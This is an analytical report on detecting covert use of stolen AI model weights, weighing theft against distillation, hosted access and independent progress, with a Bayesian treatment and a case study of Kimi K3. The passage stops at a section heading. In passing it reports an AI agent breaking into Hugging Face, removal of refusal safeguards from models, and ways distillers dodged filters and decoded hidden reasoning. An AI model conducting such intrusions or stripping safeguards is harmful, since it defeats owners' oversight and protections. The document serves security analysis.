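# Inferring covert use of stolen AI weights from downstream indicators

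## What counts as a sign that stolen AI weights are in use?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, a developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token, a fragment of text about three quarters of a word long. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions to predict the next token, and then repeats the calculation for the token after that. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it.

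A thief makes covert use of stolen weights by secretly running or further training the model. A downstream indicator is an observable effect of that use, such as a product that answers suspiciously like the model of the developer who lost the weights (the owner). The theft itself may leave traces, such as a large transfer out of the owner's network, and a building full of chips may show up in satellite images or electricity bills, but these are not downstream indicators.

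### What a copy can do and what it costs to run

A copy of a model's weights contains the same numbers as the original, so it performs equally well. The thief lacks only what the owner keeps outside the weights file, including the filters and logs on the owner's servers and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools and lets it act as an agent. A thief has to build a new harness but would not want the logs. Other safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, are often in the weights themselves. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove these safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

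A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, compared the costs of training and running leading models, and much later work on securing weights builds on it. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had taken an estimated thousands of GPU-years (GPUs are the chips that do the arithmetic) and a reported $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra had cost nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Even at half a cent, $100,000 pays for 20 billion tokens, or some 15 billion words. Besides the weights and computing power, according to RAND, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. Owners find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the file. The dollar figures have aged, but training a leading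 model still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief does not have to spend.

Training and running a model differ in the kind of hardware they use as well as the amount. Developers train on large, uniform, purpose-built clusters, but run finished models on rented chips in shared data centres in many places. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, uses this difference to explain why running models exposes them to theft. This difference also helps a thief once the weights are stolen. Two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each have enough memory for a model of one to two terabytes, and from outside they look like the servers of any firm that runs its own model. In July 2026, for example, after an AI agent had broken into its systems, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, analysed the intrusion with a downloadable model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines.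 Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as one benefit that none of the data left the company's environment. A thief gets the same benefit, since no request passes through anyone else's server.

Running stolen weights on a small scale limits what the thief can do with them. A big research effort or a popular product needs thousands of copies running at once, which requires a data centre. A thief with two servers is hard to find and produces fewer effects for anyone to notice.

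### What a thief could do, and what would show

Speeding up one's own research may be the most valuable use of stolen weights and is probably the hardest to see. A developer can use a stolen model to write code, design experiments and check results. Banerjee, in the self-described hasty blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, sees real value in this if the owner has not yet released the model. If a model made research, say, five times as fast at the owner's company, it might do the same for the thief, though a thief with fewer chips for experiments would gain less. Outsiders would not see this work, but months later they might see a capability jump, meaning a larger rise in the developer's measured performance than its earlier trend predicts.

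Selling a product exposes far more, because anyone with an account can query it. Investigators can look for a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's behaviour or weights that distinguishes it from independently trained models. They can also run a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. The owner may also have planted a canary, distinctive information that identifies a copy. Banerjee's example is a secret passphrase that triggers a response known only to the owner.

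Banerjee doubts that anyone would take that risk for money, because a state such as Russia, short of chips and without economies of scale, could not match the owner's prices unless the stolen model was both unreleased and unusually good value. *CloakLM* argues nearly the opposite, that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. They differ because Banerjee is considering a state and *CloakLM* a commercial rival. A company that already has data centres and customers could sell the model under its own brand without having to compete on price alone, so products from such companies are the main ones to suspect. A thief might instead sell the weights secretly to another government, and the effects would then appear wherever the buyer used them. Publishing the weights would be visible at once and would harm a state's diplomatic relations.

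Cyber operations leave commands, malicious programs and timings on the victim's machines. Defenders sometimes get a closer look through a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract and study attackers. Influence operations leave published text, images and the accounts that spread them. In both cases, outsiders see the output of a model working inside a harness and can seldom question the model itself.

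The July break-in at Hugging Face is an example of how people interpret such traces. On 20 July the company had not said publicly who was responsible or what kind of model they had used, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue later wrote, in a post that the German broadcaster DW quoted, that the company had suspected a frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models) "given the sophistication of the agent". The company was right that the agent came from a lab, rather than from someone who had stolen a lab's model. But the sophistication of the attack was evidence only of the class of model, not of how the attacker had obtained it.

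A thief can also train the model further, on new data or for new tasks. This takes more computing than running the model, but much less than training one from scratch, and it can serve any of the other uses. It also makes the evidence less clear, because further training can change a model's tone, its refusals and the name it gives itself. Outsiders may eventually get to examine the retrained model, as a product or a published file, and an owner willing to help can compare it with the original.

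A careful state would therefore favour the uses that outsiders see least, and would have the least reason to offer the product that investigators could test most thoroughly.

### Five explanations for the same sign

Every effect described so far has at least four possible causes other than theft.

| Explanation | What the suspect has | Where evidence might lie |
|---|---|---|
| Independent progress | A model of its own, from its own methods and chips | Chip purchases, hiring, papers, earlier models |
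| Distillation | A model of its own, trained on the outputs of the owner's | The owner's logs, as masses of systematic requests |
| Hosted access | An account on the owner's servers, honest or false | The owner's logs, as the suspect's own requests |
| Open-weight model | Weights that a developer has published, perhaps altered | The published file, for comparison |
| Stolen weights | The owner's file | Traces of the theft, or the model itself if someone can test it |

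Independent progress is faster than outsiders tend to assume. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report that extends the 2024 work from weights to methods, put the improvement in language models from 2012 to 2023 at a halving, about every eight months, of the computing needed for a given performance. A rival that matches last year's best model on a third of the computing is simply on trend. The same report raises an awkward intermediate case. Methods are spread over code, documents and conversations, and a rival who steals those will go on to train a model of its own, which from outside looks like independent progress. So espionage can lie behind a capability jump without any stolen weights. (Stolen weights, for their part, give away some of the methods that produced them.)

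Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, without access to the other's weights. It is a realistic possibility for many models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling American models on a large scale.

Hosted access is the use of a model through the owner's servers, where the owner can log and filter requests. It lets people use the strongest models on sale without stealing anything, or by stealing only a password. *The AI in APT* (Sarah A, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's hosted coding tool in 2025 to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (techyes, 2026), a repost of a Bloomberg account, describes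 a group that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model without permission in 2026. The group guessed the model's online location with the help of information from a breached contractor and one member's access as an evaluator. The account describes improper access but no theft of the model. Criminals also trade in stolen access, which can cost a victim $100,000 a day.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to run. The gap between such models and the best closed ones limits what a thief can do that a downloader cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put this gap at less than one year, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, 39 in that version, on one scale. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase "potentially years" of advantage. Given the smaller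 estimate, that looks too strong for a model already on the market, though it may hold for one not yet released. The absence of refusals does not point to theft either, because safeguards can be removed from open-weight models. Sarah A reports that the Financial Times and the safety company Alice used a free tool in May 2026 to do this to models including Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes.

A sign is stronger evidence when it rules out some of these explanations. If the suspect's system behaves like a model the owner has never offered to anyone, ordinary hosted access can't explain the resemblance, and distillation would have been much harder. The Mythos case is a reason for caution even then, because outsiders reached a restricted model without taking its weights.

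### The public record

As of 5 December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of someone stealing a frontier developer's weights and using them covertly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Some weights had leaked earlier. RAND's 2024 report counted one leading model, or two on a looser count, whose weights had leaked permanently. The two were a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model by the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Those files circulated openly, so nobody had to infer their existence from downstream effects.

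The nearest thing to a theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts other people's models. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and in its first statement it reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders got into its development machines through a breach at a cloud supplier. By 10 November the company had confirmed that the intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Chinese-language news report. 林 links the incident to the trade in stolen access, but does not name a frontier developer among the victims or mention any later use of the weights.

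A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have occurred, because owners cannot report a theft they have not noticed and do not always publish what they do notice. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), intruders took details of OpenAI's designs from an internal staff forum in early 2023, and the company did not disclose this publicly before the New York Times reported it the following year.

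The defences are not reassuring either. RAND's 2024 report distinguished five levels of security and 38 routes of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. Work on the top level, meant to stop the most capable states, has continued with the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026 and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for whole facilities, in August. OpenAI and Anthropic are well behind, at or below the third level, which may hold off criminals but not the best state hackers, according to a Financial Times report that Mehta (2026) summarised on 5 December in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

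### Base rate and likelihood ratio

Two quantities determine how far a sign should move an analyst. The base rate is how probable theft is before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the weights were stolen than if they were not. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that theft lies behind 2 in every 100 cases like the one at hand, and that the sign is five times as probable with theft as without:

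Before the sign is observed, the odds that stolen weights are in use are 2 to 98, a probability of 2%. The sign multiplies those odds by 5, raising them to 10 to 98, a probability of about 9%.

Suppose a sign is five times as likely to appear if the weights were stolen as if they were not. Theft is still improbable here after seeing that sign, because the base rate is low. If the base rate were 20%, the same sign would raise the probability of theft to about 56%.

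It is easy to go wrong by asking only how well theft would explain what one sees. A capability jump might follow 90% of thefts, but if 60% of comparable developers make such a jump without stealing anything, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The second percentage is where the competing explanations come in:

P(sign | no theft) = Σ P(explanation | no theft) × P(sign | explanation)

The sum covers explanations other than theft, namely independent progress, distillation, hosted access and open-weight models, which are treated as mutually exclusive for simplicity. As distillation becomes more common, for example, two models are more likely to resemble each other without theft, so the same resemblance becomes weaker evidence of theft.

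The base rate is harder to estimate because there are no confirmed cases to count. Analysts have to infer it from the owner's security, the suspect's skill at intrusion, and how much the suspect would gain over using a model it could download or rent. The estimate will differ between a state intelligence service and a start-up, and between a model on general sale and one that the owner has kept to itself. Two analysts who agree about every sign can still disagree about whether a theft occurred if one starts from a base rate of 2% and the other from 20%.

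## Does a sudden jump in a rival's capability point to theft?

Stolen weights may produce a sudden jump in capability, which outsiders can look for in public benchmark scores. But developers who have stolen nothing often make sudden jumps too.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, is a good test case. Some journalists treated it as a leap in capability, some analysts thought it was in line with the existing trend, and there is enough public data to check both views.

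### How Epoch turns benchmarks into one score

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a score between 0 and 100%. It stops being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right, so following a developer over several years takes many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

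expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose α is 0.1 (an invented value). A model 10 points above the difficulty should then score 73%, one 20 points above 88%, and one 30 points above 95%. Ten more points of capability add 23 percentage points to the score in the middle of the range but only 7 near the top. So when a model scores near 100%, a small error in its score causes a large error in its estimated capability.

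A computer finds the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, by using the scores of other models that were tested on both models' benchmarks. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. It leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

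The scores of leading models have a margin of error of several points. In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, the 90% interval for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, more than twice as wide as the interval for OpenAI's 2024 model o1. One reason is that few benchmarks are still hard enough. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's own version of the index, reports that most benchmarks were below the level of the company's Claude Mythos Preview, which made that model's score less certain.

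Scores also move when Epoch refits the index. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in data from around the start of 2026 and 146.5 in September, although the model had not changed. In November Epoch switched to a new statistical method with different estimates of uncertainty (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). The scores below are from September.

### How fast the frontier moves, and how far behind China is

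The frontier here means the highest score of any released model. Epoch AI found that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. Fourteen points a year is about 1.17 a month, so dividing a rise in score by 1.17 converts it to months of frontier progress. The conversion is rough. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a critique of such scales, points out that the size of a point depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

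Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, in data ending around the start of 2026. CAISI, a US government testing centre, later put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It is therefore normal for a Chinese model to match an American one released five months earlier, but it would be much stranger if the gap were only five weeks.

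### Measuring the jump to Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scored 150.5 in June 2026, and K3 scored 157.3 in July. That is a rise of 6.8 points in 34 days, equivalent to 5.8 months of frontier progress.

Measuring from K2.7 Code makes the jump look faster than it was. K2.7 Code is a coding model, and Epoch warns that specialised models may receive low scores. It scored slightly below Moonshot's previous general model, Kimi K2.6, which had scored 151.0 in April. From K2.6 to K3, the score rose 6.3 points in 87 days. The frontier would have gained 3.3 points in that time, so K3 still exceeded the general pace by about three points.

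The other comparison that matters is with the model that a thief might have taken. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. Fable 5, released five weeks before K3, scored 162.5. The gap is 5.2 points, or 4.4 months, and the published intervals show how certain it is. A 90% interval spans about 3.29 standard errors, if the errors follow a bell curve:

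- K3: (159.70 − 154.74) / 3.29 = 1.51
- Fable 5: (165.76 − 159.33) / 3.29 = 1.95
- Standard error of the difference: √(1.51² + 1.95²) = 2.47
- Gap in standard errors: (162.48 − 157.33) / 2.47 = 2.1

If the errors are independent, the two models therefore differ by only about two standard errors, and the 90% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 9 points, or from one month to eight. The errors are not quite independent, because Epoch estimates all the scores together. A mistake about a benchmark's difficulty may shift both scores in the same direction, in which case the interval should be narrower.

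An unaltered copy of Fable 5 should have scored the same as Fable 5, apart from differences caused by the harness and settings. If the two models were equally capable, a gap of two standard errors would arise by chance about one time in 25. So the scores are some evidence against K3 being an unaltered copy, and they also show that "Fable-level" was a generous description.

### Was it a leap or on trend?

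The day after K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* relied largely on Arena, a site that ranks models, where K3 had beaten Fable 5 at front-end coding. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi objected that K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The post also quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who studies the use of AI and found the model "roughly where I would expect on the curve".

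A preliminary score of that kind appears in the work of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, who calculated 155.5 from the first benchmark results. Epoch's September figure is 1.8 points higher, so the claim needs checking again. The answer depends on where the trend line starts:

| Chinese record scores used for the line | Line's value on 16 July 2026 | K3's score above the line |
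|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) to Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | about 153 | about 4 points |
| Yi-34B (November 2023) to Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | about 155.5 | about 2 points |

The longer line is steeper because it includes 2024, when Chinese developers were catching up quickly. The preliminary score was right on that line. The current score is above both lines, though the longer line's prediction is still inside K3's 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. K3 arrived between about seven weeks and about five months earlier than predicted, depending on the line, which makes it a good release but is far from enough to erase a lead.

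K3's lag behind the American frontier supports a similar conclusion. The frontier passed K3's score between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That is within Epoch's range for Chinese models, though near the short end.

Other Chinese developers' models had scores close to K3's. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had reached 153.6 two months before K3. Its successor, Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 156.4 on 2 August, and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2 on 13 August. Anyone who attributes K3's score to theft must also explain why two competitors came within about two points of it in a month. They might all have stolen something, or all distilled the same models (Anthropic has accused Moonshot and others of distillation), but a shared, ordinary cause is more plausible.

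### Jumps of the same size without theft

Epoch's table contains several rises as large as K3's or larger:

| Developer | From | To | Rise in points | Days | Months of progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | 6.3 | 87 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | R1 | 6.6 | 25 | 5.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0 | 54 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1 | 13.6 | 133 | 11.7 |
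| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark | 19.5 | 367 | 16.7 |

OpenAI's jump is the clearest case, because nobody else had released a reasoning model for it to copy. About half of the rise came with o1-mini in September 2024, and the rest with the full o1 in December. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, the rise would have taken more than two years.

DeepSeek's jump from V3 to R1 is the closest in size to K3's. The company made R1 by applying a new kind of training, aimed at reasoning, to the V3 base model it already had, and it published both the weights and an account of the method. An analyst who saw only the two scores, 133.1 on 26 December 2024 and 139.7 on 20 January 2025, would have had more reason for suspicion than with K3, because the rise was slightly larger and took less than a third of the time.

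Nearly every developer makes jumps like these. Between September 2024 and August 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai each raised their best score by at least six points over four months at least once. An analyst who watches a suspect for two years will therefore probably see such a jump whether or not the suspect has stolen anything. Seeing a jump at some point has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it hardly changes the odds of theft.

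A jump can be stronger evidence of theft if it comes soon after a known intrusion. If an owner knows that intruders reached its weights in May, the probability that a particular rival would jump by July without the stolen weights is well below the two-year figure, so a jump in that window raises the odds of theft more. But outsiders seldom know the date of an intrusion, and the owner may not know it either.

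### Why honest progress looks sudden

Developers release models intermittently, so months of progress can appear as a single jump. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Research continued in between, but the top score on the index barely rose. Thezvi describes the same effect in the race with China. Each day without a Chinese release makes China look a day further behind, and then a release seems to close the gap at once. Meta's 19.5-point jump is an extreme example, since Epoch's table has no Meta model for the year between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark.

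The owner's releases are also uneven. Anthropic employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 puts that model at about 161 points. Someone who stole it in March would have had a model about four points better than K3, which Moonshot released in July. The gap between public models can therefore shrink because the leader has not yet released a better model, and a thief with access to that unreleased model could jump further than K3 did.

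Training for the tests can also cause false alarms. A developer can tune a model to the kinds of tasks in popular benchmarks, which raises its measured capability more than its usefulness. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected this of K3 because the model seemed brittle, although Clark co-founded Anthropic and is judging a competitor.

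The choice of tests and settings can also affect how large a jump appears. Scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement, 24 of which tested vision or work as an agent. None tested cyber skills, and there was little serious mathematics. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35. Moonshot also ran every test at maximum effort, which lets a model use more computing per answer. The ECI only partly corrects for these choices. Epoch limits cherry-picking by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results for others from independent testers. But it uses each model's best result on a benchmark across the available settings, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI.

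Tests that the developer did not choose are a useful check. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scaling01 found that K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, asked K3 to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

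Such a profile can be more informative than a total. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A stolen copy should start out with the original model's strengths and weaknesses, including on obscure tests that no developer would train for. K3 came near the frontier in coding but fell well short in hacking, which would not be expected of an unmodified copy of the best American model. Further training can change a profile, though, so a mismatch does not rule out theft.

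An increase in model size can also produce a jump. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and scaling01 calls it by far the largest open-weight model. Thezvi thinks that size explains many of its gains, and doubts that K3 is much better than one should expect from a Kimi model of that size. Scaling01 is less sure that size alone would break a trend, because the earlier changes of pace had other causes. An analyst can investigate this explanation, because training such a large model takes a great many chips. A developer with no plausible way of getting them would be more suspicious than one that had been buying them for a year.

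The last common cause is a new method that spreads. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not been training models for those conditions. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning worked, other developers knew what to try, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first preview. When a method spreads, several developers should jump within a few months of one another. If one developer jumps and nobody can follow for a year, either it has kept the method secret or something else caused the jump.

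### The thief who shows no jump

Everything so far concerns a developer that releases a model much better than its previous ones. A thief who sells the stolen model, perhaps lightly retrained, would produce such a jump on the day of release. A thief who uses it only for internal research would not, because outsiders test only the thief's own models, which improve somewhat faster than they would have without the theft.

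That difference is small compared with the margins of error. Suppose a rival normally gains 10 points a year, close to the pace of Chinese record scores since R1. Suppose also that an analyst wants to see a score three points above the trend, about two standard errors for a model like K3, before taking it seriously:

| Extra speed from the stolen model | Extra points a year | Months until the rival is 3 points above trend |
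|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 18 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 4 |

These times are optimistic. They hold only if the trend is known exactly and the rival releases a model at the right moment, but two reasonable trend lines for K3 differed by more than two points. They are also measured from when the stolen model begins to improve the thief's own models, which may be months after the theft.

Comparing slopes is a better method than waiting for one high score. Hugobowne describes how Anthropic fits one straight line to its own models' scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means that progress has sped up. However, each slope needs several releases, and most developers release only a few leading models a year. Progress across the whole frontier became more than twice as fast in late 2024, and Epoch published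 its full analysis of the change in April 2026, about a year and a half later. The jump to o1 was obvious immediately, but a lasting change of pace takes longer to establish, and a 20% change at a single company would take even longer.

Even a clear acceleration could have many causes. Honest developers also use AI in their research, and a stolen model helps a thief only to the extent that it is better than the models anyone can download or rent. More chips, better data or a few good hires could easily have as large an effect.

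## How can stolen weights be told apart from distillation?

Kimi K3's benchmark scores gave little reason to suspect theft, but six days after its release the White House accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through distillation. The case helps show how distillation differs from weight theft, because much of the disputed evidence would look different if Moonshot had copied a model's weights.

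### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Moonshot's K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist", which a casual reader could take to mean that weights were stolen.

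*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that there had not been enough time. Xian wrote that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Several outside experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless". Some objected that a model's output is not copyrighted, which affects whether distillation is theft but not whether Moonshot did it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled anything. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary by the Georgetown research centre CSET that accompanies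 *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Other sources date Fable 5's release to 9 June, five weeks before K3. For distillation, the date that matters is the first day on which anyone outside Anthropic could query the model, because distillers work through other people's accounts. So the earlier date is the one to use. But even 15 days would have been enough to collect the data. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, CyberScoop reported. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, supplies two other estimates: 16 million exchanges come to 150–400 billion tokens, and DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion. At Alibaba's alleged pace:

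- Exchanges a day: 28.8 million / 42 ≈ 690,000
- Tokens per exchange: 150–400 billion / 16 million ≈ 9,400–25,000
- Tokens a day: about 6.4–17 billion

One day would therefore yield as much text as R1's whole fine-tuning set. Moonshot would then have had to train on the data and test the result, which would be a rush in 15 days but not in five weeks. Xian's joke is a good answer to the claim that all of K3 came from Fable 5, but not to the more modest claim that Moonshot had already done most of the training and added Fable 5's outputs near the end.

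A thief could use stolen weights before either release date, because the weights exist as soon as training ends. For Claude Mythos Preview, that was at least six weeks before the announcement. If a rival model had clearly borrowed from Fable 5 before any outsider could query it, distillation would be hard to defend as the explanation. K3 came out too late for its timing to distinguish theft from distillation.

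Four kinds of evidence might separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | Distillation through hosted access | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the owner's logs | Many, and systematic | None |
| Skills that the owner's filters withhold | Mostly missing | Present |
| Architecture and size | Whatever the distiller chose | The same as the owner's model |
| The name the model gives itself | Sometimes the owner's | The owner's, until someone changes it |

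### Requests in the owner's logs

Distillation requires the owner's model to answer many questions, so the owner may notice it. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, five months before K3. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

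Individual requests could look harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. They stood out because tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data that includes the method as well as the solution.

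Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and tips from other firms that had seen the same users. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. The details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly strong evidence that Moonshot had distilled Claude before February, although Anthropic has not published the data.

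Traffic can also give early warning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax did not have the new model's weights, because a company with its own copy would have little need to query it through fraudulent accounts. The same reasoning counts against Moonshot having had Claude's weights at the time, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot obtained them later.

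Fable 5 was not public in February. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI claimed in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model", but they did not quantify "significant". They described the routes that distillers use, including resellers known as transfer stations, services that obscure the user's identity, and premium subscriptions shared by teams. They advised model owners to look for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest and for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage.

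The agencies were careless with dates in at least one place. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may well have good intelligence about K3, but outsiders can't check it, and this mistake is a reason not to take every detail on trust.

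OpenAI made its own accusation of distillation on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July, counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had identified 15,000 such users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign. The users had copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another conversation to write it out in plain text. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described this as "consistent with adversarial distillation" and stated that nobody had broken its encryption or compromised a database.

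OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, and it published no technical evidence for that. The activity is also a poor explanation for K3, because the burst on 24 and 25 July came more than a week after K3's release, and 16,000 prompts are few compared with the 3.4 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report. If OpenAI is right about Moonshot's role, the campaign is better evidence about Moonshot's next model than about K3.

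If an owner searches its logs and finds no sign of distillation, that would not be strong evidence of theft, because distillers have several ways to keep out of the logs. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from the resulting Chinese model, and the American owner would see none of those requests.

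Distillers can also use answers that other people have already paid for. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, collected 6,708 agent sessions that users had posted online. The sessions contained encrypted blocks of hidden reasoning, and the researchers got weaker models from the same companies to decode 315,320 of them. They estimated that decoding 10,000 blocks would cost about $720. The strong model receives no new requests at all, so monitoring it would reveal nothing. (The method stopped working after the researchers reported it to the companies.)

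The agencies advise owners who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, to make the data less valuable. These alterations could also make this kind of evidence more useful. If the owner makes them outside the weights, a copy of the weights won't contain them, so a rival model that reproduced them would probably have learned from the altered answers. The owner would have to keep a record of what it changed and for whom.

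### Skills that the filters withhold

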